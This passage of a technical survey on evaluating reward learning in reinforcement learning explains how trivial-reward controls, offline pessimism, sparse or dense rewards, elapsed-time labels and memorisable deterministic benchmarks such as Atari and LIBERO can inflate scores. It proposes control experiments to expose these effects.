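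The maze result also held with human judges. Six participants compared clips from Maze2D-medium. A reward fitted to a selection of their pooled answers led to a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for the zero reward.

### The survival instinct

Cloning explains why a policy trained with a useless reward can match the recorded behaviour, but not why it sometimes does much better. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) attribute the improvement to pessimism combined with a bias in the data.

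Li and colleagues' theorem starts from the observation that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises whatever reward the researcher attached, subject to the constraint that the agent never leaves the recorded states and actions. They call this tendency to stay inside the data a survival instinct. Unlike cloning, it takes the long run into account. A cloned policy may copy a common action that leads to a state where the recordings break off, while a pessimistic algorithm treats that action as bad.

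The data are positively biased if every policy that solves the constrained problem also earns close to the highest possible true return. The degree of bias is 1/ε, where ε is the largest shortfall from that return. If positively biased data also cover what the best policy does, the theorem guarantees that a pessimistic algorithm with enough data learns a nearly optimal policy. The guarantee holds for every reward in the class under consideration, which may include rewards that contradict the true one. The theorem does not cover the practical difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside the data.

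#### The key and the lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a gridworld. The true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. A recorded run stops early if the agent touches the lava. Otherwise it continues until time runs out, and an agent that has reached the key can stay there.

The algorithm, PEVI, computes the value of each move from the moves that can follow it. It subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n for a move that occurs n times in the data, and it starts from pessimistic values for moves that never occur. Suppose it assigns −1 to each step without data, and the attached reward is zero everywhere. Touching the lava with ten steps left is then worth about −10, because the recordings contain nothing after that point. Waiting at the key is worth nearly 0, because the data show the agent staying there. The algorithm therefore learns to go to the key, although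 the reward contains no information about keys or lava.

PEVI learned the same successful policy from zero rewards, random rewards and the negated true reward. Behavioural cloning failed because it also copied the runs that ended badly.

#### Results on recorded locomotion

Li and colleagues then tested five offline algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 datasets from Meta-World, the suite of robot-arm tasks. They used the same three wrong rewards, drawing the random ones between 0 and 1 for each recorded step. The table shows scores for ATAC, an explicitly pessimistic algorithm, on D4RL's normalised scale, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Each score is an average over ten training runs.

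| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
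| HalfCheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On Hopper-medium, agents trained on any of the three wrong rewards did better than the agent trained on the true one. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so longer recordings are better, and a policy that keeps to the states and actions in the data has to stay upright. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, while the agent trained on zero rewards lasted almost the full 1,000.

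HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information. On HalfCheetah-medium, the wrong rewards do about as well as cloning. On HalfCheetah-expert, they do well because an agent can hardly stay inside an expert's recordings without acting like the expert. The medium-expert dataset contains both good and mediocre running, so an agent can stay inside the data by doing either. ATAC needs the true reward to tell good running from mediocre, and loses about half its score without it.

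The effect also depends on the algorithm. On Walker2d-medium, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero rewards. The score of the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past experience and a target return, barely changed, from 76.6 to 75.7. A dataset can therefore be a fair test of reward learning with one algorithm but not with another.

Results on Meta-World were mixed. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of attempts with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with negated rewards. On a hand-insertion task, zero rewards reduced its success rate from 80% to 36%. Li and colleagues had changed Meta-World so that an episode ended when the arm succeeded. They note that the original version, where successes and failures last equally long, generally lacks this bias.

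Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls from Hopper and Walker2d before training on wrong rewards. If the falls had stayed in, the data would have included lying on the ground, and the survival instinct would not have kept the agent upright. A study that leaves the falls in may see a smaller effect.

They also tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, and chose the setting with the best true score. (The decision transformer had no such setting.) The true reward therefore had some influence on the "wrong reward" results. They did use new training runs for the final scores, which could be much lower than the tuning scores. With random rewards on Hopper-medium-expert, an algorithm called PSPI averaged 101.1 in the two tuning runs but 58.8 in the ten new ones.

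### A useful property that spoils comparisons

For someone who wants a working robot, this robustness is an advantage. An offline algorithm can learn from good recordings even if nobody can write a good reward. Li and colleagues argue that this matters most where collecting examples of failure would be unethical, as in medicine, where it could harm patients. They also removed every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The resulting agents performed about as well as specialised safe-learning methods on most tasks, but had high safety costs on tasks that involved moving in a circle.

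The same property makes mistakes in the data harder to fix. If the recordings contain a social bias, attaching a different reward may not remove it. If the recorded behaviour conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct reward may not lead to the right policy.

The robustness makes reward learners hard to compare because it leaves little room for their scores to differ. On HalfCheetah-medium, Shin and colleagues' constant reward scored 97 on a scale where the true reward scores 100. Suppose that one reward learner scores 98 there and another 101. With three training runs each, chance could easily produce that gap, and so could a small difference in how the two teams tuned the offline algorithm. On Maze2D-umaze, the constant reward scores 87 points below the true reward, which leaves much more room for a difference to show. Li and colleagues make the same complaint about comparisons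 of offline algorithms, since a high score may come from an algorithm's pessimism instead of its ability to maximise return.

The trivial-reward control is easy to run here because it needs no new data or feedback. The researcher keeps the same recordings and algorithm, substitutes each of the usual uninformative rewards and the negated true reward in turn, and tunes every condition the same way. The researcher also runs behavioural cloning and trains on the true reward. Both the learned reward and the true reward should clearly beat the best of the uninformative runs. If the true reward doesn't, the dataset can't show an improvement from reward learning.

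Li and colleagues' own measure of data bias divides the best possible return by its distance from the worst of the three wrong-reward returns. If 100 is the best possible score, ATAC's results give about 12 for Hopper-medium and 1.7 for HalfCheetah-medium-expert. This shows how well an agent does even with the least helpful wrong reward. The degradation percentage is more useful for judging a reward learner because it shows how well an agent can do with the most helpful one.

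### Choosing data that need a reward

Shin and colleagues recommend recordings of random behaviour or of many different tasks. In Maze2D, for example, the recorded agent travels to one random location after another, so copying it does not lead to the target. They also taught an agent to circle a maze using recordings that contained no complete circuit.

Using random recordings does not always rule out that the data already contain the behaviour. On Hopper-random, a constant reward did slightly better than the true one, and ATAC scored 30.5 with the negated reward but 5.6 with the true one. Even when the hops are random, the longer recordings show better hopping. Random data make a safer test when every recording has the same length.

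In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets for this purpose. They trained agents on the true reward in eight Meta-World tasks, stopped when the success rate was around 50%, and kept everything the agents had done, so the recordings contain many failures as well as successes. They then trained IQL, a common offline algorithm, on the true reward and on wrong ones.

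The table gives success rates in percent. The plain learned reward is a network fitted with the Bradley-Terry model to 500 separate comparisons. Choi and colleagues' method, LiRE, uses the same number of comparisons to sort clips into ranked lists and replaces the exponential in the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear function.

| Task | True reward | Zero | Random | Plain learned reward | LiRE |
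|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press-topdown | 88 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 67 |
| Box-close | 93 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 52 |
| Dial-turn | 75 | 16 | 14 | 50 | 79 |
| Sweep | 98 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 78 |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 56 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 79 |
| Sweep-into | 79 | 25 | 23 | 25 | 49 |
| Drawer-open | 100 | 26 | 22 | 98 | 99 |
| Lever-pull | 98 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 96 |

The wrong rewards do badly on every task, so a high score is good evidence that the feedback mattered. These datasets also make it possible to see failures that could have gone unnoticed on HalfCheetah-medium. On both button-pressing tasks and on Sweep-into, the plain learned reward did no better than a reward of zero. Too little training was part of the reason. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward network for 5,000 passes through the comparisons instead of 300, success rates on these three tasks rose to between 25% and 36%.

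They built a second group of datasets that mixes expert recordings with random behaviour and recordings of other tasks. On the Box-close version, agents trained with the true reward succeeded in 65% of attempts, compared with about 4% for agents trained with zero rewards. A good test can therefore include expert data if the agent needs the reward to pick out the relevant recordings.

Choi and colleagues ran the wrong-reward control only with IQL, which relies less on pessimism than ATAC does. When Li and colleagues trained both algorithms on Hopper-medium-replay with zero rewards, IQL scored 15.5 to 16.5 points, similar to behaviour cloning, while ATAC scored 65.7.

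Researchers still test preference learning on offline control benchmarks. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) presents a method meant to tolerate mistaken labels. Its returns stay consistent with up to 20% of the labels wrong, while a competing method can lose as much as 73% on some datasets. Consistent returns would be weak evidence of this tolerance on a dataset like Hopper-medium, where ATAC did well with entirely random rewards. The competitors' losses are more informative because they suggest that the reward matters on at least some datasets.

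Rajaram and colleagues also report how closely the learned rewards correlate with the true ones. This correlation is a useful addition to the return, because a constant reward never varies and so cannot do well on it. The control is still necessary, because the correlation does not show how much of the return came from the recordings.

When a paper covers both walking and maze tasks, as *PrefMoE* does, the scores for individual datasets are more informative than the average, because high scores on walking tasks that need no reward can hide a failure on the mazes.

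## Check how often the environment signals progress

Fixed recordings can already contain the right behaviour, but an agent that acts for itself has to find it. Some environments make that search easy by giving frequent signs of progress. Three properties can have this effect, and people often treat them as one.

A dense true reward arrives on most steps, as when a simulated runner earns points for its speed, while a sparse one arrives rarely or only at the goal. Under the hidden-reward protocol, the agent doesn't see the true reward, but a simulated judge bases its answers on it, so more of those answers are informative when the reward is dense.

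Progress on a task can be visible in the state even when the agent earns no reward. Bricks disappear in Breakout, and a shirt gets flatter as a robot smooths it. A person can therefore tell which of two clips is further along even if the agent scored no points in either, and a reward network can learn to recognise how advanced the task looks.

A guided world is designed so that exploring it leads towards the goal. In a platform game such as Super Mario Bros., most new scenery lies on the way to the end of the level. An agent that looks for anything new will make progress, so it relies less on the learned reward.

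An environment can have one of these properties without the others. A runner on a featureless track earns reward at every step, but its surroundings look the same at step 900 as at step 100. A shirt-folding task may give a single point at the end, even though each fold is visible.

### How many comparisons end in a tie

In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, each clip lasted 25 steps. Suppose that events that earn points occur independently with probability p at each step. Two clips contain 50 steps, so the probability that neither clip earns anything is

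(1 − p)⁵⁰

This is about 8% when p = 0.05 and about 95% when p = 0.001.

A simulated judge reports a tie when neither clip earns any reward. The training loss treats a tie as half a vote for each clip, so it is lowest when the two predicted reward sums are equal. Predicting zero reward everywhere meets this condition, and a long run of ties does little to train the network to predict anything else.

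Two clips can also tie because they earned the same number of points. If every event is worth one point, the total share of ties rises to about 27% at p = 0.05 and stays at about 95% at p = 0.001. Out of 5,500 comparisons, about 4,000 would have a winner at p = 0.05 and about 265 at p = 0.001.

Longer clips leave fewer pairs empty. With clips of 250 steps, the share of empty pairs at p = 0.001 falls from 95% to 61%, but the network has to divide the credit for each vote among ten times as many steps. Christiano and colleagues note that empty pairs were fairly common in games with sparse rewards, though never a large majority, and that the network still learns a good deal from ties if they are not too common. The independence assumption is rough, since points often come in bursts and a better player earns them more often.

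Freire and colleagues' Branching task, which has ten two-way choices, is an extreme case. A random agent makes all ten choices correctly once in 1,024 attempts, so two random episodes tie about 99.8% of the time. Even after the agent finds the goal once, it may not learn to return. The reward network has not been trained on the goal and gives it an arbitrary value, probably lower than that of familiar, moderately good states. The agent then learns to avoid the goal, and the judge gets no more clips of it.

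Freire and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, and tested three ways of making the agent's behaviour more varied. They slowed policy training, made the agent act at random 10% of the time when collecting clips, or added a bonus for situations that were rare in the comparisons. All three raised the return on Branching, though slower training helped only modestly. The bonus did badly on two other tasks, probably because it made the agent explore too much. These results suggest that the method's main difficulty on Branching was finding the goal rather than interpreting the comparisons.

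### How much information a dense reward contains

A dense reward can give an agent enough information to act on without any other observations. In *Reward as Observation*, Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026) trained policies whose only input was the history of their own actions and rewards. If the reward depends on the distance to a target, the agent can search for the target as in a game of "hot and cold". When the reward rises after a step left, the target is probably on the left.

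These policies reached 95% of the performance of policies with full observations when moving a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole and 70% in a car-racing game. Training helped them by also pushing their actions towards those of an expert with ordinary observations. Performance also fell as the tasks gained dimensions. In a one-dimensional version of the target task, the policy earned 98.7% of the maximum reward, but in six dimensions it earned only 57%, while a policy with full observations still earned 99%.

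Byrd and colleagues argue that the approach is infeasible with a sparse reward, because the agent would get no useful feedback for most of each run. They did not test this. They replaced the racing game's original sparse reward with one based on the car's heading and its distance from the next waypoint.

A simulated judge that compares clips using a dense reward also gives the learner information about progress, because each answer shows which clip is closer to the target, even if both are far from it. If the reward were given only at the target, the judge would report a tie between those clips. Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks had dense rewards, so the 700 comparisons that were enough there are a poor guide to how many a sparse-reward task would need.

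### Games that reward curiosity

Agents trained without a task provide evidence that many games lead the player onward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments without the environment's reward. They also hid the ends of episodes, so the leak from endings described earlier cannot explain the results. A network predicted the consequences of each action, and the agent's reward was the squared error of the prediction. This encouraged the agent to seek out situations that the network could not yet predict.

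Predicting raw pixels worked badly, so the network predicted a compressed description of the next screen. One version used a network with fixed random weights to produce the description. Another learned a description from which it could work out the agent's last action, which should focus the description on things the agent controls. Across 48 Atari games, agents with the learned description scored higher than a random agent in 75% of games, and agents with the random description did so in 70%. For most of the training period, the figures were about 71% and 67%.

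In Breakout, a curiosity-driven agent can learn to score points because every brick the ball destroys makes the pattern of the wall more complicated and harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the familiar full wall returns and offers little to be curious about. The agent therefore tries to stay alive and break bricks, which also earns points. This limits the effect of hiding the end of an episode and restarting immediately, because the restart still sends the agent back to a familiar place.

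Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score often go together because game designers are good at arranging challenges that guide players through a game. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random ones, and in Pong, the agent learned to prolong rallies instead of winning points.

Randomness can also mislead a curious agent. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal, agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents could not predict the next channel, so they kept earning the bonus by watching television. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

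Random play is therefore too low a baseline for a reward learner scored on Atari games, because a score above it is weak evidence that the feedback was needed. The study doesn't show that feedback is unnecessary in three-quarters of Atari games, since scoring above random play is still far from playing well.

### Time order as a stand-in for reward

If a task visibly advances, a reward learner can do well by rating later moments above earlier ones. D-REX, the method from the earlier survival-bonus experiment, builds on T-REX, which may have done this. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) gave T-REX 12 demonstrations of each Atari game, ranked by their true scores. T-REX cuts short clips from two demonstrations, labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better, and fits a reward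 with the Bradley-Terry formula.

In all but one of the games, T-REX also required that the better clip start no earlier in its game than the worse clip. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing clips at random. They suggest that it avoids comparing the end of a bad game with the beginning of a good one and encourages a reward that rises as the game advances.

But because of the requirement, the rule "the later clip is better" predicts every label correctly, except when both clips start at the same step. If the screen shows how far a game has advanced, the network can fit the labels without learning anything from the ranking.

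The learned rewards fit this explanation. In Breakout, the screen with the highest predicted reward had many bricks missing, and the one with the lowest had a full wall. In Space Invaders, the highest predicted reward went to a screen with every alien destroyed, and the lowest to the start of the game. These would also be sensible rewards for the two games, so the examples can't show whether the explanation is correct.

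In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues replaced the true ranking with labels from crowd workers, who watched pairs of demonstrations and chose the better performance. The table compares the results. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Accuracy of crowd labels | T-REX, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
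| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

In Beam Rider, the crowd's labels were not much better than chance, yet T-REX scored about as well with them as with the true ranking. Brown and colleagues take results like this as a sign that T-REX tolerates noisy labels, but time order could also explain the results. The clip that the crowd's label favours still can't start earlier than the other, so the rule "later is better" fits wrong labels as well as right ones.

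Enduro is the exception. T-REX scored no points there when it compared short clips, so it compared whole demonstrations instead, without the rule about starting times. With crowd labels, its score fell from 587 to almost nothing. The labels for Enduro were also the least accurate, so the missing rule may not be the only cause.

Survival is another possible explanation. Like D-REX, T-REX made its Atari rewards positive at every step. In Beam Rider, the earlier control agent that received +1 per step scored higher than T-REX did with either set of labels, but in Enduro the control agent scored zero.

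T-REX failed completely in Hero. With demonstrations from human novices, it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and did worse than the best novice in Ms. Pac-Man. Brown and colleagues point out that these games involve mazes and several competing objectives. Sparse reward can't fully explain these results, since Ms. Pac-Man gives points for almost every pellet.

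On the MuJoCo tasks, Brown and colleagues tested a different kind of time order. They ranked the demonstrations by when a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. The resulting policies travelled further than the best demonstration in seven of eight conditions, the same number as with the true ranking. Nobody had to judge the demonstrations, but the agent had trained on the true reward, so the order of its attempts contained information about that reward.

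### Robot tasks with setbacks

Many recent robot reward models learn from elapsed time on purpose, because it automatically provides a label for every frame of a video. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that these methods often assume that later states in a successful demonstration are closer to completion. *TimeRewarder* (2025), for example, learns to predict how far apart two frames of an expert video are in time, and turns the predicted progress into a reward for each step.

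The assumption fails when a robot loses ground. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, describe a robot that smooths a garment and then wrinkles it again when its grip slips. If the recording has T frames, the usual label for frame t is t/T. Over the next H frames, this label rises by

(t + H)/T − t/T = H/T

whatever the robot does. The slip earns as much credit as the smoothing. On the recording it came from, elapsed time is thus a constant reward. It can become informative only when a model combines it across recordings, where similar states occur at different times.

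For each frame, UR-VC finds similar frames in other recordings and averages their time labels to get a corrected label. In 150 cloth-folding recordings, the corrected label was about to fall noticeably at 13.4% of frames, whereas elapsed time can never fall.

The evidence that the correction helps a robot is weaker. A policy trained with the corrected labels succeeded in 142 of 180 attempts, compared with 131 for a policy trained without any progress labels. Eight of the 11 extra successes came from one of the six table backgrounds, and Zhao and colleagues trained only one policy of each type, so the difference could easily be due to chance. They also didn't report results for a policy trained on uncorrected time.

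The scoring rule can also reward an estimator for tracking elapsed time instead of progress. One common measure checks how closely an estimator's progress values follow the order of the frames, so a program that only counts frames gets a perfect score. An estimator that correctly lowers its estimate when an object is dropped loses points. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares estimates with targets that fall during labelled mistakes.

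The paper used two robot tasks, parcel handling and scanning and storing medicine bottles. Only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake in the parcel task, compared with 25 of 120 in the medicine task. The paper's estimator, REMORA, predicts a range of possible progress values, then picks a likely value close to its previous estimate. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the whole task.

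| Estimator | Parcels (few mistakes) | Bottles (many mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 1.10 | 3.31 |
| REMORA, using the median prediction instead | 1.09 | 6.04 |
| SARM, an earlier method | 1.77 | 3.47 |

The two versions of REMORA have practically equal error on parcels, but the version that uses the median has nearly twice the error of the other on bottles, so a researcher who tested only on parcels would have missed the difference. The tasks also differ in other ways, and Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the estimates, not the performance of a robot trained on them. They trained all three estimators on targets that include mistakes, so none of them represents elapsed time alone.

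Other recent reward models also try to handle setbacks. In *ARS* (2026), a robot has to turn on a stove and put a pot on it, and the progress estimate falls when the robot accidentally switches the stove off. *Robometer* (2026) detects failures from drops or stalls in its progress estimate. According to *Event2Reward* (2026), Robometer learns from time labels on expert demonstrations and from comparisons between whole attempts, so real failures can contribute to its training.

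### When people see progress that the reward misses

Infrequent rewards don't always make learning from people harder. In Enduro, the agent has to overtake other cars, which it seldom does when driving at random. Ordinary training with the algorithm Christiano and colleagues used therefore had trouble getting started. Training with their simulated judge had the same difficulty because the judge's answers were based on the same reward.

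Human judges gave credit for partial progress, which is why their labels worked better than the true reward. If neither of two clips showed the car overtaking another, a person could still prefer the one in which the car was catching up.

The advantage was specific to that algorithm. DQN, another standard algorithm, did about as well when trained on the true reward as the agent trained on human feedback. Human feedback doesn't guarantee success in Enduro either, as the T-REX experiment with crowd labels showed. A possible but untested explanation for the different results is that Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips of less than two seconds while the agent was learning, whereas the crowd workers compared videos of demonstrations.

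Enduro therefore shows that a simulated judge can make reward learning look harder than it would be with people, which is the opposite of the usual concern. This can happen when the true reward is sparse but the state visibly advances.

### How to run the check

The easiest step is to report how many of the simulated judge's comparisons were ties, at the start of training and later. Researchers can then use three control runs to test the three kinds of help.

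In a curiosity-only run, the researcher trains the same algorithm for the same number of steps on prediction error alone, with episode endings hidden. An agent trained on the learned reward should score clearly higher than this curious agent. A low score for the curious agent doesn't prove that the feedback was needed, because a random element such as the television can distract it without affecting the agent trained on the learned reward.

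To test whether elapsed time alone works as a reward, the researcher trains the same reward network on the same clips, but labels the later clip in each pair as better instead of using the judge's answers. For T-REX, this would mean shuffling the ranking while keeping the rule about starting times. If the agent scores as well as before, the ranking contributed little. The test data should include setbacks, so that the later clip is sometimes worse.

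A researcher can make the reward sparser by having the simulated judge ignore each reward event with a fixed probability, while still scoring the policy with the full true reward. If the judge keeps one event in 50, p falls from 0.05 to 0.001. The judge's reward is on average a fixed fraction of the true reward, so the best policy stays the same, but the comparisons contain less information about it. Giving all the points at the end of the episode would also make the reward sparser, but it would add the separate problem of delayed consequences.

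The third control also needs a run of ordinary training on the thinned reward. If that run fails too, the agent may be unable to find the rewarded behaviour, as in Burda and colleagues' maze. Matching the true reward then means little, because an agent that learned nothing would also match it.

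## Check whether a memorised sequence of actions would do

In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same start always give the same result, so an agent that finds a successful sequence once can repeat it without looking at the screen. Engineers call this open-loop control. A closed-loop policy chooses each action in response to what it observes, so it can adjust when something goes differently.

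Deterministic environments especially exaggerate how well learning from demonstrations works. The agent is given a good action sequence at the outset, whereas an agent that learns from comparisons has to come across one before a judge can prefer it. If the starting state is also fixed, replaying a single expert recording earns the same return again, for a normalised score of about 1, with no reward learned. Behavioural cloning also looks better than it should, because a clone that reproduces the recorded actions exactly never drifts off the recorded path.

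### An algorithm that only memorises

The original Atari console had no source of random numbers. In the Arcade Learning Environment, almost every game starts in the same state and responds to the same actions in the same way. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues used an algorithm they call the Brute to measure how well memorisation could do in these games.

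The Brute stores every history it has experienced as a branching tree of actions and the screens that followed. In a deterministic game, trying an action once after a given history shows what that action will always do there. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the best total score available from each point. It then follows the best sequence found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It treats every history as unique, so nothing it learns at one moment of the game helps it at another.

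Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to defeat memorisation. At each frame, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. A new action starts only a third of a frame late on average, and three or more frames late about 1.6% of the time. Even these short delays soon disrupt a memorised sequence. If it contains 20 changes of action, the probability that all of them happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

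The team trained the Brute and DQN (the standard algorithm mentioned earlier) on the true score for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions. The table shows their average scores over the last 100 episodes.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
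| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With them, it lost 96% and 90% of its score in those games, while DQN's score never changed by more than 11%. A third algorithm, which used hand-designed visual features, lost 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, so sticky actions can also lower a closed-loop learner's score.

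Memorisation didn't work in Freeway. But in an earlier comparison with a different scoring protocol, the Brute, which memorises action sequences, beat the best learning method at the time in 45 of 55 games. A reward learner that matches a strong baseline in deterministic Atari games may therefore have learned very little about how to play them.

### What other kinds of randomness fail to catch

A common earlier remedy makes the agent wait for a random number of steps, from 0 to k, before it starts to play. Everything after the wait is still deterministic, so the agent can memorise one sequence of actions for each possible start. With k = 30, it needs at most 31 sequences. In Freeway, the wait has no effect.

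Another remedy starts each episode from a random point in a game played by a person. This tests the agent in more varied situations, but a method like the Brute can still memorise what follows each starting point. Scores also become hard to compare, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer win the full 21 points. Both remedies still allow exploits that need perfect timing, such as a bug in Q*bert that Machado and colleagues mention.

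Random frame skips disrupt a memorised sequence by making each action last for an unpredictable number of frames. However, every action still takes effect immediately, so frame skips don't expose a policy that depends on perfect reaction time. The agent also can't respond to new events until its current action ends.

### How determinism hides mistakes in inference

A deterministic environment can also hide flaws in a method of inferring rewards. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in its simple form, assumes that a demonstrator produces a trajectory τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. This makes sense when the demonstrator's actions determine the trajectory, but in a stochastic environment the trajectory also depends on chance.

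Freire and colleagues built a four-state task called RiskyPath to expose the problem. From the start, the agent can take a safe route through a middle state to the goal. It can also gamble on a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a pit the other half. The goal gives a reward of 1, the pit −100 and the other two states 0. An episode lasts five steps, and the agent stays in the goal or the pit once it gets there. The possible totals are

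safe route: 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3

lucky gamble: 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4

unlucky gamble: 0 − 100 − 100 − 100 − 100 = −400

The gamble is worth −198 on average, so an expert always takes the safe route. The simple model treats a lucky outcome of the gamble as something the expert could have chosen, and assigns it e⁴/e³ (about 2.7) times the probability of the safe route.

The same assumption distorts the reward when the method learns from the expert's demonstrations. If the learned reward is m for the middle state and g for the goal, the safe route totals m + 3g and the lucky gamble totals 4g, so the model makes the safe route exp(m − g) times as likely as the gamble. The demonstrations contain only safe routes, and the model can fit them only by making m larger than g. For the safe route to be ten times as likely, m must exceed g by 2.3, although the goal is the better state.

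This calculation assumes that nobody waits in the middle state. If waiting is possible, the best fit still gives the goal the highest reward, but the lucky gamble remains the most likely trajectory, at about 46%. The size of the pit's penalty is also hard to recover. A reward of −2 per step there already makes a trajectory with four steps in the pit about 3,000 times less likely, so the demonstrations contain almost no evidence that the true value is −100.

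Freire and colleagues found that the simple method did poorly on RiskyPath, while a later version based on causal entropy did well because it evaluates each action by the average of its possible outcomes. In a deterministic gridworld the two versions make the same predictions, so you can't tell from a good score there which would work where outcomes are random.

### Fixed layouts in robot manipulation

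Robot benchmarks usually vary the starting state a little, but a memorised movement may still work if the variation is small. LIBERO, a widely used suite of simulated tabletop tasks, has this problem. It provides 50 human demonstrations for each of 130 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. Researchers mostly use it to test vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Most of these models copy demonstrations and learn no reward, but the same weakness would make a reward-learning method look better than it is.

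*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, scenes, objects and goals as its training tasks. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) gives a hint of how well blind replay works in such scenes. For that paper's training data, the researchers replayed the first three demonstrations of each task in LIBERO's Goal suite and dropped those that failed. They kept 27, which is nine in ten if they used all ten tasks. This shows that recordings can work again in the simulator, but not how they would score from the benchmark's test starting positions. Zhou and colleagues don't report that score either.

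#### Moving the objects

LIBERO-PRO changes one aspect of a task at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested three models that scored above 90% on the standard benchmark. The success rates of two of them, OpenVLA and π0, fell to zero when the objects were moved or the task was changed. Under the same changes, the third model, π0.5, achieved its best result with moved objects in the Goal suite, succeeding in 38% of attempts.

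The models' movements looked memorised. In a task that required picking up salad dressing, the arm made its usual grasp even after the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup or removed it entirely. Replacing the instruction with "xxx" barely changed the movement.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 10,030 variants of LIBERO tasks, made with seven kinds of change. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97% to 60% when the main camera was moved and to 37% when the arm started in a different pose. Under the same two changes, π0's fell from 94% to 16% and 7%. Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate much less, apparently because its actions often didn't depend on the instruction. With a blank instruction, its success rate in the Object suite hardly changed. When the instruction named a different object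 in the same scene, its success rate dropped almost to zero.

A high score on LIBERO-Plus doesn't guarantee a high score on LIBERO-PRO. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites a published LIBERO-Plus score of 85.7% for π0.5, which averages only 21% on LIBERO-PRO's swapped objects. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports a similar gap for its own model, with 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 9.5% on swapped objects. LIBERO-Plus averages over many changes that leave the target where it was, such as lighting and image noise, so a memorised movement can still succeed under them.

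#### Whether the failures prove memorisation

When Fei and colleagues gave several models only black images, success rates fell to nearly zero, so the models were not simply replaying memorised actions without using the images. But a model could also fail this test if it used the image only to recognise a familiar scene and then replayed the movement that went with it.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is more cautious than its predecessor, warning that such failures don't by themselves establish memorisation. It tests 17 policies on eight tasks, with 22 changes made before the episode and 20 made during it. Standard scores ranged from 64% to 98.5%, and changes during the episode lowered them by 17 to 33 points.

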